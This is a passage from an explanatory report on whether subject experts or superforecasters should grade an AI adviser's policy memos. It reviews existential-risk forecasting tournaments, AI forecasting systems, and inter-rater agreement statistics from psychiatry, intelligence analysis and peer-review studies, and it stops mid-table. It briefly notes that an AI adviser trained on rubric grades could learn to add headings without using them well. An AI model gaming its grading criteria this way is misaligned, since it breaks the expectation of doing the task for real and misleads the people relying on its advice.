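| Event by 2100 | Experts in that field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same |

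The groups agreed about asteroids, where the geological record gives a rough frequency, but disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI, where no such frequency exists. An adviser on release approval also has no such frequency to work from, so a developer should expect the choice of raters to matter.

Four months of argument changed little. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash", and that news during the tournament may explain part of the experts' shift. Some exchanges stalled quickly, with an expert citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk and a superforecaster replying that this was one philosopher's opinion.

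The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group and more support. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 subject experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

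The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Much policy advice consists of such arguments, since nobody can demonstrate the effects of a law that doesn't exist yet. The two groups could therefore score the same memo differently even if they agreed on every fact in it.

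It's hard to say how much of the gap comes from expertise, because the two groups also differed in who joined and who dropped out. According to a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI risk. According to another comment, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions weren't worth their time.

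Subject experts and superforecasters may also disagree less about which policies a legislator should support than about the risk itself. Karger suggested that people who disagree tenfold about the risk might still support many of the same policies, though the tournament didn't test this. In the 2023 project, one sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

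### Who was right about AI progress

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. Both did far better than members of the public, but as individuals they did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

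The experts' forecasts about AI were clearly less wrong. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
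| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts may have understood AI better, or they may just expect fast progress in whatever they study. The climate questions give some support to the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but they were more accurate only on AI.

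Later evidence on AI supports the same conclusion as the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts, from March 2025, also underestimated progress.

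Some forecasts were closer. In one survey about AI progress during 2025, the median forecast for the best result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute now follows both groups through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. A developer who hires three AI experts might therefore have heard quite different views from another three.

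On one LEAP question, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts or the public did. They predicted that AI would pass the superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028, while experts predicted 2030 and the public 2033. Superforecasters were the group with professional knowledge of this task.

These results favour using AI experts to judge any claim about what AI models will soon be able to do. Assuming that models will improve slowly could ruin a memo on release approval, and superforecasters have been more likely than AI experts to accept that assumption. The results are much weaker evidence about who can predict how a new government agency will perform.

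The institute also checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with any particular view of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a developer can't use short-run accuracy to tell which group is right about the danger that release approval is supposed to reduce.

### Grading is a different task from forecasting

Forecasters estimate how likely an event is, while graders judge someone else's reasoning, often on a question that no event will settle. Good forecasters might be good graders if both tasks depend on the same habits, such as looking for missing considerations and distrusting overconfidence. But some people may forecast accurately because they have a feel for base rates (how often similar things have happened before), without being especially good at assessing arguments. Karger notes that the Good Judgment Project measured the accuracy of forecasts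 but not the quality of the explanations.

*Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on forecasters as graders. Users of a large geopolitical forecasting site wrote comments on questions and rated one another's comments. The researchers compared those ratings with two measures of usefulness: whether readers changed their forecasts after seeing a comment, and whether the change made the forecasts more accurate.

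Highly rated comments and useful comments tended to have different features. Forecasters gave higher ratings to comments that mentioned business dealings and material things, although such comments were no more useful. Comments that improved forecasts tended to have more complex sentences, with words such as "although" and "because" that connect clauses. So people who practise forecasting can still reward the wrong features when they grade. The study had no subject experts for comparison, and they might do no better. Tetlock's experiments suggest that experts judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence.

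The comments were also easier to evaluate than policy memos, because the events they discussed eventually happened or didn't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to pay people for good answers when outcomes can't be checked. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, forecasters earn more the closer their answer is to the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. If they think the other group is honest and competent, the best way to predict its median is usually to work out the right answer. On questions with known answers, people paid this way did about as well as people paid for accuracy. The researchers then had superforecasters use the method to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent, a question about untried actions like those in the memo.

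A developer could adapt this for ratings by paying each rater for accurately predicting the median rating from a separate group. Raters would then have a reason to read carefully and leave out personal quirks, but also to repeat whatever they expect others to believe. Suppose the median rating of the memo is 5 among AI policy specialists and 3 among superforecasters. A superforecaster paid to match the specialists would have a reason to write 5, even after finding the gap in the bill's coverage that makes the memo's main argument fail. It would be safer to collect both each rater's own score and their prediction, and to train only on their own score.

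For its long-run questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every kind of risk, though knowing what other people think about extinction is different from knowing how likely it is. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. They think participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when embarrassing feedback on accuracy was far off. That explanation is plausible for both sides, and raters of strategic advice get almost no such feedback.

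Answers to questions that ask people to predict others' judgments are also easy to misread. The institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader found an error in how it had presented one such question.

Superforecasters came closest to grading a policy memo when Good Judgment had them review Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. His argument has six premises, the first being that it will become possible to build such systems by 2070. The superforecasters, some of whom also had expertise in AI, gave a probability for each premise and explained their reasons. Philosophers and AI researchers who had reviewed the report earlier estimated the overall risk at anywhere from far below 1% to more than 50%.

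A developer could learn from plenty of the criticism in these reviews, but the reviews mostly record whether the reviewers believed the premises. A reviewer can think an argument is excellent and still consider its conclusion unlikely. The two sets of reviewers also worked at different times and with different instructions.

No published study appears to have asked superforecasters and subject experts to grade the same policy advice and then checked which group's scores were better. The tournament's data would allow an inexpensive first test, because members of both groups voted on which explanations were useful. Researchers could check which group's votes more often went to explanations that made teammates more accurate on the questions with known outcomes.

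### The case for each group

The case for superforecasters is their independence and how they handle uncertainty. Few have built careers on supporting or opposing release approval. People who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI safety specialists, so agreement among those specialists partly reflects who entered the field. Superforecasters are also used to asking how often similar things have happened. If the memo assumes the agency will be running within a year, a superforecaster is likely to look up how long other new agencies took.

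Their suspicion of long arguments has a mathematical basis. If a conclusion needs five steps to hold and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of only

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

It is a serious mistake to present a memo's conclusion as nearly certain just because each step seems convincing. Subject experts who know the argument well may no longer notice this mistake.

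Superforecasters also have a practical advantage for a developer who needs hundreds of careful ratings. They were much less likely to drop out of the tournament, and in the 2023 project the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more of their deadlines.

The first reason to choose subject experts is that only they are likely to notice certain errors. A generalist may not know that "release" can include free downloads, or that a test can miss an ability that appears after someone modifies the model. Raters without this knowledge end up judging how reasonable the memo sounds. A superforecaster can look up missing facts only if they know what to look for.

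Experts also have an advantage when the past is a poor guide. Superforecasters earned their records in fairly ordinary times, and their habit of expecting slow change hurt their forecasts about AI. A sceptical grader might reject a sound argument for preparing early because nothing like the predicted event has happened before. Long arguments are often wrong, but a grader who distrusts them all equally can't help a model learn to produce better ones, because the ratings won't separate good arguments from bad.

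Some people belong to both groups, and they may be the best raters available. Arb's review suggests looking for AI professionals who are keen on forecasting. One commenter on the review saw forecasting platforms mainly as a more reliable way to identify real experts than checking for a PhD. A developer could give candidates from AI policy a few dozen forecasting questions and favor those who do well. This would screen out some overconfident people, though it would not prove that the rest can grade advice.

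### What AI forecasters change

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater whose accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market's prices. In a spring 2026 tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. According to the article, the best AI systems and the best humans were too close to rank, and AI will be well ahead within a year if the trend continues. The article leaves open whether progress will level off near the human level.

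Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes how much this means. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it points out that the human scores date from 2024, that AI systems answer different questions, and that many of those questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. In *Not So Fast*, it adds that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Copying a price can produce an acceptable forecast without showing any judgment. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against relying on claims of parity based on past events, because information about the outcomes can leak into the test. It also notes that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

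Those contests are old by the standards of the field, and the direction is clear. For a developer collecting ratings, this mainly affects cost. A forecast from one AI system took five minutes and $8, while hiring human superforecasters for a question can take weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. A developer could give raters an AI forecast for every prediction in every memo. Human superforecasters' probabilities would then add less, and their value as raters would depend more on whether they can judge reasoning, the ability researchers have tested least.

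AI forecasters don't solve the grading problem, because their track record comes from the same kind of question as that of human forecasters. An experiment by Alur and colleagues shows that skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee skill at assessing forecasts. They ran several AI agents on each question and asked another model to assess the agents' forecasts and give a final probability. Its answers were substantially less accurate than a simple average of the agents' forecasts, because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The system improved when the model instead looked for points on which the agents disagreed and searched for facts that could settle them. Raters of memos could likewise use AI to find and check disputed facts before scoring.

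### Dividing the memo between the groups

Subject experts and superforecasters have different weaknesses, so a developer should have each group rate different parts of the memo. The division below follows from the evidence on forecasting, but nobody has tested it on grading.

| Claim or question | Who should grade it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers the releases that worry the memo's author | Experts in technology law, with the text of the bill | They know where definitions tend to leave gaps |
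| Nobody can recall a model after people download it | AI engineers | This is a technical fact |
| The agency could find dangerous abilities that a company missed | People who test AI models | The answer depends on what tests can detect, and on how fast models improve |
| Competition pushes companies to release early | Both groups | Experts know how companies decide, and superforecasters can ask how strong the evidence is |
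| The agency will manage to hire testers, and delays will be tolerable | Superforecasters, starting from AI forecasts | Other new agencies provide base rates |
| The memo is as confident as its reasons justify | Superforecasters | They have practice in matching confidence to evidence |
| The legislator should vote for the bill | Both groups, with separate scores | Neither has a record on this kind of question |

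Subject experts should grade the facts first and write down any errors, and the superforecasters should read those notes before they judge the memo's confidence. Otherwise a superforecaster could give a high score to careful reasoning about a power that the agency doesn't have. The notes should contain corrections and evidence but not the experts' opinion of the bill, so that the superforecasters' scores stay independent.

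Vague claims need rewording before a superforecaster can usefully rate them. "The agency may struggle to hire" could become "the agency will employ at least 50 full-time testers two years after the law takes effect" (an invented threshold). The superforecaster gives a probability and compares it with the confidence expressed in the memo. Scoring the memo's forecasts after the two years have passed is a separate task.

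The developer should keep the two groups' scores for the recommendation itself separate. If, to use invented figures again, subject experts give it 4.5 and superforecasters give it 2.5, a model trained on the average of 3.5 would learn a compromise that neither group had argued for. The written reasons may show that the experts expect dangerous models within three years and the superforecasters don't. In that case, the experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to lean towards their view of the timing. If the groups instead disagree about how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, neither knowledge of AI nor a good Brier score can settle the question, and the memo should put that choice to the legislator.

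## Measuring how far experts disagree

Once experts have scored a batch of memos, a developer can check how much the scores depend on who gave them. The four main statistics for this are the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. The same ratings can show high agreement on one of these and low agreement on another.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

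The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with the same answer}}{\text{all items}}.$$

It is easy to understand, but people who guess also agree some of the time. Two people who each flip a coin to decide which of two memos is better will agree in half of all cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

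Here $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater gave each answer as often as before, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two experts prefer the same memo in 70% of comparisons and chance gives 50%, then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40.$$

Chance agreement can be much higher than 50%. In an invented example, two experts decide whether each of 100 memos is fit to send to the legislator. Each approves 90, and they agree on 86. If each had picked 90 memos to approve at random, they would be expected to both approve 81% of the memos and both reject 1%, so chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.22. The experts each rejected ten memos but had only three of them in common, even though an agreement rate of 86% sounds better than 70%.

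In its basic form, kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. This form therefore suits comparisons and yes-or-no verdicts better than ratings from 1 to 5.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two experts each get it wrong with probability $e$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

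$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

With $e = 0.2$ this is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. Two experts who agree only 68% of the time could therefore each be right 80% of the time. Agreement is lower than accuracy here because the two disagree whenever either one alone is wrong.

This calculation fails if the experts tend to make their mistakes on the same comparisons. In each row of the table below, the experts agree 68% of the time.

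| Situation (invented) | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Accuracy of each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all comparisons equally hard | 64% | 32% | 4% | 80% |
| 36% of comparisons are obvious, and the experts guess on the rest | 52% | 32% | 16% | 68% |
| The experts share a mistaken belief | 44% | 32% | 24% | 60% |

The four specialists who assumed that the release-approval bill covers free downloads belong in the last row. Under the formula, both experts could even be wrong 80% of the time, because $e = 0.8$ gives the same 68%. A developer can't determine which situation applies from agreement alone, and also needs some comparisons with known answers, such as a memo against a copy of it with a factual error added.

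### Harsher raters and raters who disagree about the order

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same memo, often measured as the squared difference. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if ratings of the same memo differ as much as ratings picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

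The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the memos and not from the raters or chance. An ICC of 0.37 means 37% of the variation comes from the memos. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores correlate at 0.37 would agree on which of two random memos is better only about 62% of the time.

A small invented example shows how these statistics treat two kinds of disagreement.

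| | Memo 1 | Memo 2 | Memo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Ana and Ben never give a memo the same score. Their agreement rate and alpha are both 0. But they rank the memos in the same order and differ only in harshness, so adding 2 to each of Ben's scores would make them match Ana's. Ana and Carla have the same average score, but the memo Carla scores highest is the one Ana scores lowest, and adjusting for harshness would not help. Averaging Ana's and Carla's scores gives every memo a 4, so a reward model trained on those averages would learn to score all three memos equally.

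A developer can tell harshness from differences in ranking by calculating two versions of the ICC. The *absolute agreement* version counts harshness as disagreement, while the *consistency* version ignores it. For Ana and Ben, the absolute agreement ICC is 0.33 and the consistency ICC is 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend routinely calculating both, because a consistency ICC above the absolute agreement ICC shows a systematic difference between raters.

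Correcting Ben's scores is only safe if he and Ana rated the same memos, or random samples from the same batch. If the developer had sent Ben the worst memos, his low average would be accurate. The correction also doesn't establish whose standard is right, which matters if the developer wants to know whether a memo is good enough to use.

In practice, harshness may explain little of the disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian research funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and their scores differed from each application's mean by 0.57 points on average. Removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced this difference by only about 1.5%. Nearly all the disagreement was about particular applications, which adjusting reviewers' averages cannot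 remove.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how far experts agreed when rating AI models' advice about mental health. As with policy advice, no test can establish which answer was best, and the consequences may take years to appear. However, the raters were certified psychiatrists with a common medical training, whereas AI policy specialists come from many professions, so one might expect the psychiatrists to agree more.

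The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models each answered 90 messages, producing 360 answers. The three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings. They then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, working alone and without knowing which model had written it. The table shows their agreement on each quality.

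| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (stating the AI's limits and when to seek professional help) | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
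| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings falls below that. Even for correctness, which the rubric tied to clinical evidence, the ICC was only 0.204.

Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. The six answers with the widest disagreement were all about suicide or self-harm. On average, though, the psychiatrists disagreed considerably about every subject, and somewhat more about suicide. Scores lay an average of about 0.60 points from the raters' mean for answers about suicidal thoughts and for those about hallucinations, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the subject with the least disagreement.

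After the psychiatrists rated the answers, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally accepted answers that avoided harm. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer might drive people away. Expert C stressed that an answer suitable for one cultural community could be wrong for another.

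They also had different standards for boundaries. Expert C gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4 on boundaries.

A difference in harshness is a more likely explanation for the negative alpha on boundaries than the researchers' interpretation, which is that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. On boundaries, A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13, and a gap that wide can make alpha negative even if both put the answers in the same order. The slightly positive ICC also suggests that they didn't reverse each other's order. Adding 1.7 points to C's scores to correct for harshness would not make them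 much more useful, because a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 reveals very little about which answers are better.

C gave the lowest average score for empathy but the highest averages for both harm scores. Jafari and colleagues interpret the high harm scores as C seeing more danger in the answers, but a 5 in their rubric means "no foreseeable harm", so C apparently saw the least. A developer should therefore correct for harshness separately for each quality, and make sure everyone knows which end of the scale is good. The two harm scores had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists barely distinguished how bad the harm would be from how likely it was.

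### Whether more raters would help

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve such disagreement, because it comes from different clinical philosophies rather than careless measurement. In their own data, however, averaging does make the scores more reliable. For all qualities together, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. With enough psychiatrists, the average would nearly match that of a second large group of psychiatrists.

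Their objection is better understood as a question about what a stable average would mean. Suppose (again with invented figures) that half of all psychiatrists give an answer a 2 if it lacks an explicit reminder, while the other half accept a referral and give the same answer a 4. The average rating from a hundred psychiatrists would be close to 3, a score none of them gave. It would reliably measure the balance of opinion in the profession, and it would change if the developer hired more people from one side. Ratings of the release-approval memo could split the same way between experts who find a year's delay acceptable and those who don't.

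A larger panel would still show how widely each philosophy is shared, which three raters can't show because each philosophy has only one representative. If fifty psychiatrists' scores for boundaries formed two clusters, the developer would know that the profession has two standards. If they formed one cluster with C far outside it, C's standard would look like a personal one. Jafari and colleagues call for more panels before anyone draws broad conclusions.

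It's also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from philosophy. The gaps between the psychiatrists' averages are too consistent to be chance, and the interviews explain some of them well, but people can find good reasons for a score after giving it. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how much their own ratings would have changed a month later. A developer can easily measure this by having experts rate some memos twice. If an expert gives the same memo a 2 in March and a 4 in May, the change is error rather than philosophy, and averaging removes much of that kind of error.

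### Rating intelligence reports

The closest test on policy work comes from US intelligence. Congress required standards for intelligence analysis after the September 11, 2001 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The resulting directive requires analysts, among other things, to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue logically. An office in the intelligence community grades reports with a detailed rubric based on these standards. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people would give the same report the same grade.

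Fifteen raters graded 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. They were humanities graduates and doctoral students with experience of marking essays. Before starting they trained for two hours, grading sample reports in small groups and discussing the differences until they agreed on how to apply the rubric. The ICC for one rater's total score was 0.366, which is still poor. The ICC for averages of several raters rose quickly:

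| Raters averaged | ICC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report. Even with three, the measured agreement varied considerably depending on which three were used (95% interval 0.42 to 0.80). Dropping one criterion, on the use of charts and other visual information, raised agreement among three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Developers should therefore check agreement on each criterion before paying for more experts.

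Some raters felt that the rubric gave marks for the presence of a feature, such as headings that separate evidence from assumptions, even when the writer had used it badly. One described a report that scored highly for its clear message but didn't answer the question. Others complained that a writer who explained a probability badly could score lower than one who gave no explanation. An AI adviser trained on these grades could learn to add the headings without using them well. Marcoci and colleagues state that consistent grades may not be accurate.

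Like the release-approval memo, the reports are written arguments about an uncertain question for a policymaker. But each problem came with all the information needed to solve it, and the raters had no public position to defend. Experts on AI policy would have to judge claims that go beyond the text, about a bill many of them already have a view on. Their agreement could easily be lower than 0.366, though their knowledge might help them spot the same factual errors.

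Most of the evidence on AI experts concerns their forecasts, which differ widely, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel showed. If Karger is right that experts with different forecasts may still favour many of the same policies, raters could agree on the memo's recommendation but disagree about the forecasts behind it. A developer should therefore measure agreement on the two separately.

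### Professional work and peer review

Professional graders in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time. They could also call two pieces equally good, so chance agreement depends on how often they did so, and we can't calculate a kappa by assuming it was 50%. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, which is close to the human figure, but a better grader could agree with them more often than they agree with each other. In the earlier example with independent errors, two experts agreed with each other 68% of the time, while a perfect judge would have agreed with each of them 80% of the time.

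Peer review offers much more data on how far experts disagree. Grant reviewers, like raters of policy advice, judge a detailed plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. In both cases, nobody learns what most of the rejected plans would have achieved. Grant reviewers usually have less political interest in the answer than experts judging a bill.

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports on a mock version of the review process at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Agreement (alpha) was 0.084 among individual reviewers. After panels discussed the applications, alpha rose to 0.665 within panels but was −0.052 between them. Reviewers had come to agree with the rest of their panel, but not with other panels that discussed the same applications. High agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that another group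 of experts would give the same scores.

In a 2018 study with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, the same team estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at exactly zero, with a 95% interval up to 0.14. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain in *When zero may not be zero* that all 25 applications had been good enough to win funding, so they differed little in quality. When the items are nearly alike, the ICC is close to zero however careful the reviewers are. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that peer review is arbitrary, although others have cited it as proof.

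Erosheva and colleagues looked at 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best two thirds of the applications, the estimate for one reviewer fell to zero. As an AI adviser improves during training, nearly all its memos become fairly good, and the reward model has to tell good ones from slightly better ones. An ICC measured on a batch with many poor memos will overstate how reliably experts can make that distinction.

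*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) shows a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts may notice more issues on which informed people differ, or that funders may send them the most complex applications. Either way, developers shouldn't expect more specialised raters to agree more.

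Another way to measure reliability is to repeat the whole process with different people. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, did this in 2021, after a similar experiment in 2014. The organisers sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent sets of reviewers, and neither the reviewers nor the people supervising them knew that a second copy existed. This design measures the consistency of the final decision, including the effect of any discussion, whereas an ICC for individual scores does not.

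A developer could send a random tenth of the memos to a second panel and compare the verdicts. The comparison has to account for the acceptance rate, which affects how often the panels would agree by chance. If, for example, each panel approved a quarter of the memos at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. With that acceptance rate, an observed agreement of 80% would give a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.47.

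### Which figures can be compared

| Task | Raters | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing professional work (*GDPval*) | Professionals in the same occupation | Agreement rate | 71% |
| Rating AI answers on mental health (Jafari and colleagues) | Three psychiatrists | ICC, one rater | 0.087 to 0.295 |
| The same | The same | ICC, average of three | 0.223 to 0.556 |
| Grading intelligence reports (Marcoci and colleagues) | Fifteen humanities graduates and doctoral students | ICC, one rater | 0.366 |
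| The same | The same | ICC, average of three | 0.608 |
| Reviewing grants in Norway (Hesselberg and colleagues) | Reviewers at four funders | ICC, one rater | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Reviewing NIH grants of all qualities (Erosheva and colleagues) | NIH reviewers | ICC, one rater | 0.34 |
| Reviewing 25 funded NIH grants (discussed by Erosheva and colleagues) | 43 reviewers | ICC, one rater | 0 |
| Mock NIH review, before discussion (Carnes and Pier) | Individual reviewers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.084 |

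*GDPval*'s 71% is an agreement rate, which includes agreement by chance, while an ICC is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. The 71% therefore doesn't show that *GDPval*'s graders were about twice as reliable as the raters of intelligence reports. The psychiatrists' ICC of 0.556 on active listening is for the average of three raters, so it can't be compared with the ICC for a single rater of intelligence reports.

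Even comparing two values of the same statistic can mislead if one set of items varies more than the other. Among the Norwegian funders, reviewers for the Kavli Trust typically scored an application a full point away from its mean, while reviewers for the Foundation Dam were only 0.54 points away. Yet Dam had the lower ICC, 0.18 against 0.26, because scores varied much less from one application to another. A developer should therefore report the average difference in points alongside any ICC.

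The single-rater figures for psychiatrists and for intelligence reports are the most comparable, because both studies used the same version of the ICC. But the figure for intelligence reports is for a total over eight criteria, in which some of a rater's errors cancel out, while each of the psychiatrists' figures is for a single quality. The higher figure for intelligence reports therefore doesn't show that the doctoral students who graded them are more reliable than psychiatrists.

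## How to reduce disagreement without hiding it

A developer whose experts disagree can have them discuss the memos, average more ratings, or keep only the ratings the experts feel sure of. Any of these can raise measured agreement, but some of the increase may not reflect real agreement, because one rater may give way to another or the developer may discard the memos that experts disagreed about. The closest test of discussion and filtering comes from a related task, judging proposals for AI safety research.

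### How TASTE collected its ratings

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI safety researchers judge proposals for research projects. As with grant applications, the researchers judged each plan before anyone knew how it would turn out, but these projects were only four months long and someone could eventually run the experiments.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then rated the 135 proposals as follows.

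1. Four researchers separately read the three proposals for a question. They scored each one from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their judgment on that question.
2. The four split into two pairs, and the partners in each pair discussed their disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence.
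4. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

Researchers counted as preferring the proposal they scored higher, and ties didn't count, so guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The comparison with the other pair matters because partners can talk each other into the same mistake. In the mock NIH grant review, for example, discussion made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with other panels.

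The task was also hard because the proposals were similar in quality. An AI had already picked the three proposals for each question from 80 candidates, and 72% of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3.

### What discussion changed

The table shows how often researchers agreed with the other pair about two proposals for the same question.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
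| Weak | 56% of 109 comparisons | 46% of 91 |
| Medium | 49% of 149 | 42% of 136 |
| Strong | 59% of 70 | 68% of 58 |
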